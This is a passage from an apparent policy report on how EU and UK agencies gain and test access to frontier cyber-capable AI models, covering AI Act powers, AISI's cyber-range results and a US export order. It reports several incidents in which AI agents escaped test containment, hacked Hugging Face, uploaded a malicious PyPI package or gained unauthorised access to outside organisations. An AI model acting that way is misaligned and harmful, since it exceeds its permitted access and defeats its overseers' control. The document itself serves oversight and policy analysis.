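Press accounts give different lengths for the delay because they count from different events. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners. The Next Web counts five months from April, when Anthropic announced the earlier Mythos Preview. Both are correct. ENISA received a newer model than the one Europeans had first asked for.

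ENISA still did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, which is restricted and has different safeguards, according to the Commission's spokesperson in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider told Techzine that Britain's AISI did not have it either, so Anthropic does not seem to have singled out the EU.

The Next Web also contrasted Anthropic's five months with the week or so that OpenAI needed for Astra, which makes OpenAI look faster than the evidence can show. ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, so OpenAI was adding a model for an existing user, while Anthropic was admitting a new one. It would be fairer to compare the time from each company's offer to ENISA's first use of a model. That took about 102 days for Anthropic and could have taken anywhere from a few days to nearly four months for OpenAI, because the starting date is missing.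 OpenAI was certainly quicker to make an offer.

### The terms and the tests

Few of Anthropic's terms are public. Techzine reports that Anthropic allows ENISA to use Mythos 5 only for defence. According to The Next Web, neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of the model ENISA has. So it is unclear whether Anthropic reduced the safeguards for ENISA's tests, as developers often do for CAISI.

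Regnier's statement gave no details of the tests or of who would see the results. Access to the results matters because ENISA is supposed to support 27 member states. If it finds a flaw in software that several governments use, it can tell the software's maker through the normal disclosure process, but it is unclear whether it may also warn those governments straight away. Glasswing's partners gained the freedom to share findings in May, and ENISA may have the same freedom if it joined on the same terms.

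It is also unclear where ENISA runs the model. The European Commission planned for ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, to build a secure test platform with simulated environments. Techzine gives the end of 2026 as the target date, so ENISA began its tests some months before the platform was due. The day before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The same could happen at a testing agency that isolated the model poorly.

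ENISA does not appear to have published any findings from either company's models by early December. Britain's AISI published its results for Astra on 1 December, about three months after Astra's release, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI exists to test models and still took that long, so ENISA's lack of published findings is not yet surprising. ENISA may also have reported privately to the Commission or to member states.

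### National agencies after April

ENISA's access does not necessarily help the BSI or France's agency, ANSSI, which protect their own governments' networks. It is unclear whether the BSI has obtained a Mythos model since its talks in April. OpenAI mentioned working with national cyber agencies but did not say which ones or whether all of them had received a model.

In October, Plattner called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient and predicted turbulent times, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). She was criticizing the industry's promises in general, so her remarks are weak evidence of what the BSI had obtained.

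### Why Anthropic's model took 156 days

Anthropic made its offer about 54 days after announcing Mythos, and ENISA waited roughly another 102 days for the model. The two periods may have different causes.

Anthropic's own choice is an obvious possible explanation for the first. The company selected Glasswing's members itself and had already given AISI the model, so it could in principle have served a foreign public body. But the White House's objections in late April may have made Anthropic reluctant to add more users.

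The Commission may also have been slow to ask. Theurer was still calling for an official request on 29 April, and Regnier said on 11 May that the two sides had not discussed access. Bloomberg reported on 28 May that officials were planning to make a request. If that was the first formal request, Anthropic agreed within days. But LaCasse described the Commission as already pushing for access in early May, and Sioli said talks had "not yielded" access, which suggests that her office at least wanted the model. The Commission may have made its wishes clear without a formal request.

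Security conditions are the best-supported explanation for the second period, because both EU sources and an ENISA official described them as unfinished in June. According to Techzine, Bloomberg reported months of argument over the nature and scope of access, which suggests that the two sides disagreed about more than security. OpenAI's published requirements were lighter in at least one respect. In May, an organisation seeking access to its most permissive cyber models could simply attest that its staff used a phishing-resistant sign-in method. Anthropic may have asked for more, or ENISA may have needed time to build what Anthropic asked for.

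The American order directly accounts for only 18 of the 102 days. Its effects may have lasted longer, since Techzine reports that even after 30 June only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5. It is unclear when Anthropic became free to offer the model abroad again, and whether it needed the US government's consent to offer it to ENISA.

The Commission could not compel Anthropic to give access in the spring because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and Anthropic had not put Mythos on it, as heise online noted. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and ENISA had the model 39 days later. The Commission has not said that it used these powers or that the prospect of them changed Anthropic's mind. The talks had been under way since May and might have ended in September anyway. The Next Web presents ENISA's tests as an early example of the act being applied,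 but ENISA does not enforce the act.

Knowing when ENISA's secure arrangements were ready would help distinguish between these explanations. If they were ready in July, Anthropic or the US government probably caused most of the remaining delay. If ENISA finished them only in September, Europe caused much of the delay itself.

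## The EU's plan for access to frontier models and its powers under the AI Act

ENISA obtained its models through separate talks with each company. During those talks, the European Commission proposed a common route for European organisations to request such models. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July as COM(2026) 577, lists nine key actions, none of which obliges a provider to give anyone access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Under the AI Act, the Commission has binding powers over the same companies to check and reduce a model's risks, but these powers do not entitle a European agency to use the model for defence.

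### The Blueprint for structured access

The Commission accepts that providers may have good safety reasons to restrict a model with advanced hacking abilities. It complains that providers often do not disclose how they choose who gets access, and that many of them are outside Europe. The Commission plans to write guidance with ENISA, called the European Blueprint for structured access.

The Blueprint should contain criteria for different types of organisation, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. Under Anthropic's criterion for Glasswing, a regional hospital had little chance of joining. European criteria for hospitals could include the effect on patients when a hospital's own systems fail, but the provider would still decide whether to apply them.

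The European Commission also wants security conditions so that giving organisations access does not create undue risk, but it has not yet listed any. Agreed conditions would save time, because each national agency or power company would otherwise have to work out its own arrangements. ENISA's arrangements with Anthropic, for example, were still unfinished in June.

The Blueprint would encourage providers to give early notice of planned access programmes. Anthropic had already picked its first partners when it announced Glasswing, so European agencies could only ask to join late. Under the plan, organisations with access to the same model would also share what they learned. For example, a ministry could explain to a bank how to reliably tell real flaws from false alarms. The plan mentions this sharing only among organisations with access, so a hospital without the model might not hear of a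 flaw that the ministry had found in software they both use.

The Blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a provider or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access, as the US government did in June. The plan does not name any measures for this. The Commission cannot lift another government's order, so the useful steps are probably the ones organisations take beforehand, such as keeping a second provider's model or an open-weight model ready.

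Separately, the Commission will explore with member states whether they could use EU funding to buy access together. Joint buyers would have more bargaining power than a single ministry, and a contract would give them rights they could enforce in court. But a contract would be little help against an export order, which an American provider must obey regardless of what it has promised its customers.

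According to the plan, the Blueprint will not introduce new obligations for providers. The Commission promised the Blueprint for the last quarter of 2026 but does not appear to have published it by early December.

### Evaluating, testing and enforcing

The Commission distinguishes between evaluating a model's risks, testing it as a defensive tool and enforcing the law, though all three can involve running the same model on the same simulated network. Suppose a model can break into a copy of a hospital's systems. An evaluator wants to know how dangerous this ability would be in an attacker's hands and whether the provider's safeguards would stop the attacker. The hospital wants to know whether the model finds flaws reliably without disrupting its scanners. An enforcement official wants to know whether the provider assessed and reduced the risk as the law requires.

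| | Evaluating risks | Testing for defence | Enforcing the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Outside evaluators, including a planned EU body | Public authorities and companies, on a platform organised by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start | 2027 for the EU body | End of 2026 for the platform | 2 August 2026 |
| What can follow | A report that helps the provider and the AI Office judge the risks | A decision on whether and how to use the model | Orders and fines |

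Most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU. The European Commission therefore plans to invite bids to set up a European evaluation capacity, which must cover cybersecurity. It also plans to propose criteria for qualified evaluators. The new body will give providers the option of a European evaluator, and its results will inform the AI Office's work, but it will not certify that a model complies with the law.

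The testing platform will not supply models. Participants will bring their own access keys, pay their own costs, use their own tools and take responsibility for their own methods. An organisation that no provider has granted access could therefore test only openly available models. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre will control who uses the platform and combine the results. Companies can offer existing cyber ranges for the project and may receive some of the combined results in return, subject to confidentiality rules.

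ENISA probably tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra for defence, since Anthropic allows the agency to use Mythos only for that purpose. Providers may still worry that what ENISA learns about a model's dangers will reach the officials who can fine them. The plan says the platform is not meant for checking compliance, but it contains no explicit rule against using the platform's results that way. ENISA also supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

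This worry may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to have Britain's AISI evaluate their models. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) attributes the preference to AISI's lack of regulatory power.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 55 of the AI Act places four extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models:

- They must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses.
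- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence, loss of control over a model, and chemical and biological incidents among the risks. Article 55 therefore covers attacks that people carry out with a model and attacks that a model carries out without instructions. It also covers theft of the model.

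These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish violations until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Models that were on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's powers become more intrusive from Article 91 to Article 93. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, either because that information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts for the evaluation. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has drafted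 rules for selecting the independent experts and for the procedure before a fine, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

A provider risks a fine for violating its duties, giving misleading answers, or refusing the Commission access for an evaluation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports the same limits.

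The Commission holds all of these powers, and ENISA has none. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that from August "access to models will become mandatory" where necessary, Agence Europe reported, but she was describing access for supervision. The AI Office could use Article 92 to examine how well Mythos writes exploits, but the article does not let the BSI run Mythos on German government software.

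The strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the EU market, would also work against the Action Plan. If the Commission used it because of a model's hacking abilities, European defenders might lose access to the model, while attackers elsewhere might still have it. A fine or an order to improve safeguards would avoid this problem, so the Commission has good reason to try those first.

It also has limited staff for the work. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported. A Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts supports them. Its members can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluating models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

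### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks but gives little detail about how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of that detail. Signing is voluntary. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. A provider that does not sign must still meet the act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

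The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. A signatory must send the AI Office any available outside evaluations with its own report on the model. The planned European evaluators can therefore contribute to enforcement through their evaluations, even though they will have no powers themselves.

Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this part of the code, which divides the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. For a model with strong hacking abilities, this should mean that a specific person is responsible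 for the risk of cyber misuse and someone else checks their work.

The code also gives staged release as an example of a safety measure. This weakens the Commission's complaint about restricted access, because its own code gives providers a reason to restrict a dangerous model. The Blueprint could reconcile the two by describing how a provider can stage a release for safety and still treat European applicants fairly. A provider that followed the Blueprint might then be able to cite its access programme as evidence of managing risk, which is a modest incentive but the only one the plan offers.

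### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests as more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

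Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

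That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but it found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

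The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November. The AI Office had asked the two companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and security practices. The Scientific Panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so these requests look like a separate round from those of August.

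The Commission was cooperating with Anthropic while investigating it. On 11 September, the day after praising Anthropic over ENISA's access, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered a question about OpenAI's agents by saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

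Whether the act covers these incidents is disputed. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. The exemption does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", and both agents reached real companies. But the act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

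The AI Office can avoid part of this dispute by asking about the companies' general practices. If OpenAI isolates its models badly during tests, that may also be evidence of how it manages the risks of models it already sells in Europe. The exemption would be a bigger obstacle if the Commission tried to fine a company for the test itself.

The same disagreement affects evaluation before release. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that providers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. Bertuzzi reports that technology companies dispute whether the rules apply that early. If the companies are right, the Commission may have to wait until a model launches to compel answers about it, and an attacker could be using the model by then.

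By early December, as far as is publicly known, the Commission had used only one of these powers, the power to demand information. It had not announced a compulsory evaluation, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a fine under them.

### Where reports of flaws and attacks go

The Action Plan relies mostly on existing channels for information about software flaws. ENISA runs the European Union Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. A hospital can use it to check whether a product it owns has a known problem. The catalogue is of little use for a flaw that a model has just found and that is still confidential.

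The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, creates a confidential channel called the Single Reporting Platform. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning to a national incident response team and to ENISA within 24 hours. This duty applies from 11 September 2026, and the law applies in full from 11 December 2027.

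Most of what frontier models find falls outside this duty. When Mythos discovers a flaw that nobody has exploited, the manufacturer does not have to report it through the platform, and neither does Anthropic, because it did not make the product. ENISA may therefore hear about a flaw only after an attack has begun, unless the manufacturer or the finder chooses to tell it earlier. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not require providers to tell ENISA about these flaws, because it concerns incidents involving the provider's model, and the reports go to the AI Office.

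The European Commission wants ENISA to make the database and the reporting platform able to handle the number of flaws that AI now finds, and to connect them better with national and global databases. It also wants member states to update their rules on coordinated disclosure. None of this requires a provider to share unpatched flaws with European agencies.

The plan is even vaguer about threat intelligence, which would include what providers see when attackers use their models. ENISA "should explore ways to assist cooperation with AI providers" on sharing it, but the plan sets no deadline and does not specify what providers would share. This is a serious gap because a provider may notice an attacker preparing to break into a European power company before the power company sees anything unusual.

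The Commission offers more practical help with patching. By the end of 2026, ENISA is to launch a pilot campaign to match important open-source projects with sponsors, which could lend maintainers skilled staff or AI tools. The Commission also plans a competition to develop an AI system that helps security teams fix flaws. These measures address the patching bottleneck that Glasswing exposed. They also do not depend on any one American provider, since sponsors can use whichever models they have.

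### The dispute over dependence on foreign models

Bertuzzi described the plan as offering little beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies, and Le Monde Informatique called it timid in the headline *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité*. The Commission largely concedes Europe's dependence, warning in the plan that Europe will remain a user of models that "others can suddenly switch off" unless it builds its own computing power, models and data infrastructure.

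The plan's funding is small compared with that ambition. The Record cites €200 million for research and development in AI and cybersecurity, and €100 million for investment in strategic defence technology companies. It compares these sums with the roughly $125 billion that Meta was expected to invest in 2026, which is about €300 million a day. The comparison is a little unfair, because the European money is not meant for training a frontier model. But the Commission estimates that frontier AI will need hundreds of billions of euros, most of which would have to come from private investors, and it has only begun consulting on a new equity fund to attract them.

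The Commission answers that the EU already has strong laws and now needs to apply them. Virkkunen said the EU was "not starting from scratch" and pointed to the AI Act and the cybersecurity laws that member states must put into practice. She presented the Blueprint, the testing platform and investment in European models as additions to these laws. She also argued that failing to build European frontier models would cost more than building them.

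The EU can do more than make recommendations. The AI Act binds American providers that sell in Europe, and EU cybersecurity laws require hospitals, banks and power companies to manage their risks whether or not they have a frontier model. The EU's powers over access are weaker. The Commission can fine Anthropic for a poor risk assessment, but it has no comparable way to make the company admit a European hospital to its programmes, or to stop the US government from cutting off the hospital's access.

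Open models can partly reduce the EU's dependence on foreign governments for access. A foreign government cannot switch off a model that a European agency has downloaded and runs on its own computers, but the agency may have to accept a model several months behind the best. The Commission encourages organisations to start using open models now to find flaws and detect attacks. It also aims to let them run advanced models in the EU's AI Factories, which are publicly supported computing centres, but gives no date. Bertuzzi reported that Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued in the debate on the plan that Europe depends on others mainly for infrastructure rather than for models.

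## The United Kingdom's agreements with AI companies and its model tests

Unlike the European Commission under the AI Act, Britain's AISI cannot demand a model from a company, but companies often let it test their models before release. In 2025 the British government agreed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that describe this cooperation in general terms.

### The three memoranda

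AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is the British party to all three memoranda.

| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security research | Continue existing research with AISI | May explore safety research and safeguards | Joint research on safety, security and resilience |
| Information | Data from Anthropic's Economic Index | May develop a technical sharing programme with AISI | More technical exchange on capabilities and risks |
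| Access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" for AISI |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

Anthropic made few new security commitments in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), under which the company and AISI continue to study AI systems' capabilities and security risks. Anthropic's Economic Index covers how people use its models across the economy, which may help ministers plan for changes in employment but is of little use for defending networks.

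Google DeepMind made the firmest commitment, agreeing to give "priority" access to its models. But the two sides did not define "priority", which could mean access before release or only access before other outside testers, and they set no number of days. According to DSIT, the company also agreed to share signs that AI progress is speeding up, and to explore with the government how AI could find and fix threats to national networks.

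None of the three memoranda is legally binding. All are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so the companies and AISI may have separate contracts on matters such as confidentiality or the protection of unreleased models. The government has not published any such contracts alongside the memoranda. Google DeepMind's memorandum also rules out financial commitments and requires a separate agreement before the parties share personal data.

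None of the three covers publication, so AISI's readers cannot tell from them whether a company may see a report in advance, delay it or ask for changes.

The wording of these agreements does not reliably show what access AISI gets. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's memorandum mentions access, but Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI gave it an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI was also testing Google DeepMind's models before that company promised priority.

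### What later arrangements added

AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in addition to the department's broader one. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and collaboration between the two teams. The first research areas include monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and measuring AI's effects on the economy. Monitoring a model's reasoning could help show whether it is planning something harmful, but neither line of research directly helps a hospital or power company defend its network.

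DSIT's relationship with Anthropic became partly commercial when the department chose the company to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will at first help people find work and training. Anthropic says the project builds on the 2025 memorandum.

DSIT therefore runs the institute that tests Anthropic's models and also uses Anthropic as a supplier. A critical test result could embarrass the department for choosing the company. There is no evidence that this has affected AISI's work, and its published results on Mythos did not play down the model's dangers. But the memoranda offer little protection against such a conflict. Anthropic's has no clause on conflicts of interest, and the one in Google DeepMind's covers only future procurement.

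### How AISI and the NCSC divide the work

AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC knows how organisations defend real networks and what they can reasonably change. AISI also consulted the NCSC when building its recent cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which models attempt attacks.

When AISI publishes a result, it leaves most of the practical advice to the NCSC. In April it recommended basic precautions such as security updates and access controls, and referred readers to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protecting organisations against common online attacks. After using frontier models to find and fix several mistakes in the setup of its own cloud systems, AISI told other defenders to consult the NCSC's list of questions before trying the same thing. The exercise also helped protect AISI's research systems, which is important because companies trust the institute with unreleased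 models.

On 1 December, the day AISI published its Astra results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few hospitals can patch that fast, so reducing exposure may be more realistic for them.

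A separate government team, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, tries the models in everyday defence. DSIT and the NCSC run the centre together, and it is exploring how to use frontier AI safely across government. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in practice. AISI's results can help the centre choose a model, but not predict how many false alarms it will raise on a ministry's network.

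### Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways in April 2026. One used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It scored slightly below 73% in AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5, so small differences between models on these tasks mean little.

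Each task tests a specific skill, but an attacker has to combine many skills across several computers. So AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps, starting by finding out what is on it. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. Mythos was still improving near that limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more computing would probably have done better.

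Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, that rise could easily be chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

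AISI concluded from the May results that a provider can make a model noticeably more capable without releasing a new one. The results of a pre-release test may therefore be out of date within weeks, and AISI needs continuing access to detect such changes.

In the April test, The Last Ones had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore said only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

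### GPT-6.2 Astra, from early access to publication

AISI built harder ranges to answer that question. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, working with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberate weakness.

OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, with its cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested this version from 10 to 13 November. AISI also tested two earlier OpenAI models on the range.

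| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | None |
| Median cost of model use | $168 | $429 | None |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

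Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with an 80% success rate would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The difference would matter little to an attacker who could repeat a failed run for $168.

OpenAI launched the model about a week after the tests and rated its cyber capability "Critical", the company's highest level of concern. Neither OpenAI nor AISI appears to have published what AISI told the company during that week. OpenAI would have had time to change the rating or tighten a safeguard, but probably not to retrain the model. More generally, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release.

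AISI published its results in a blog post and a technical report on 1 December, 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. By then customers had been using the model for about two weeks. OpenAI could act on AISI's findings before launch, but a company deciding whether to disconnect an old server had to wait for the public report.

### How far the Astra results go

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that, because the safeguards were off, the results do not show what an ordinary customer can make the models do. The results are most relevant to what the models could do for attackers who get around the safeguards, or for anyone who obtains a less restricted version. They also indicate what a future open model might do, since anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards.

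Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, had no active defenders. The median run lasted 15 hours, long enough for a good security team to notice something unusual and disconnect the affected machines, but the fastest run would have fitted into one night. AISI's results cannot show how often defenders would have caught the model, or whether it would have hidden its activity if it had a reason to.

A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Without that extra access, they might have succeeded less often or taken longer. The error matters less for comparing models. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed every time, the newer models are clearly better at this kind of attack.

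AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. OpenAI defines two ways for a model to reach that level. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy results are good evidence for the second but weaker evidence for the first, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network that AISI built.

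### The White House's request in September

AISI nearly lost its early access two months before it published the Astra results. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The first may have been Mythos 5.1, which Techzine's source said AISI did not have in early September. It is unknown whether Anthropic withheld that model by choice or at Washington's request.

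The memoranda gave Britain no legal remedy.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had since reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its access before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra four weeks later. If the request had still been in force, AISI might have had to wait for the US review or the launch, and then perhaps test a version with its safeguards on.

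### What voluntary access is worth

AISI's access gives the public a check on companies' statements about their own models. Anthropic justified restricting Mythos by citing its hacking abilities, and outsiders without the model could not judge whether the company was exaggerating. AISI has run the same cyber-skill tests since 2023, so it could check the claim by comparing Mythos with earlier models, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out.

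Early testing also helps defenders estimate how long they have before attackers get similar models. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra might become available for anyone to download between March and June 2027. That would give organisations less time than the 9 to 12 months ENISA expected in July.

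AISI needs less cooperation from developers to test open models because it can run them on its own computers. In July, it and its American counterpart jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). AISI depends most on developers' goodwill when testing the strongest closed models, for which early warnings are most useful.

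The provider decides when AISI gets a closed model and which version. Four days were enough to test GPT-6.2 Astra, although AISI must have run several attempts at once. Four days would have allowed only two median-length runs of GPT-6 Astra one after the other. A company in a hurry to launch could leave AISI too little time for a slow or complicated test, and AISI could do little except refuse to take part or say publicly that the test was incomplete.

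A provider can also cite AISI's results to support its own risk rating. This is fairly harmless in Astra's case because OpenAI had already chosen the more alarming rating, though the rating also helps OpenAI market the model to security teams. The bigger danger is that a company will cite an unsuccessful attack in a short test as evidence that its model is safe. That would be a mistake. Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, for example, but a newer version of the same model completed the range a month later.

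Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models before they go on sale in Britain. That would help if a company refused testing without good reason. But it might also make companies less open, since AISI reportedly appeals to them partly because it is not a regulator. They might hand over only what the law required, which could mean the public version with its safeguards on. A British law also could not stop the US government from telling American companies not to share an unreleased model abroad.

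## The US export order of June 2026 and Washington's agreements with AI companies

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off that evening for every customer, including Americans, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a few Glasswing partners.

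Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI institute, and had let the government test Fable 5 before release. The government still issued a compulsory order that affected the company and its foreign partners.

### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which nothing crosses a border. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office, the rules treat that as an export to Canada.

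Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence to provide the models to any destination or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's citizenship. A billing address does not reveal it, and one corporate account may serve staff from several countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the models also run inside other companies' products, which send requests automatically. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm,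 reports that the department gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship, which could allow it to keep serving Americans under a similar order.

### The argument over Fable 5's safeguards

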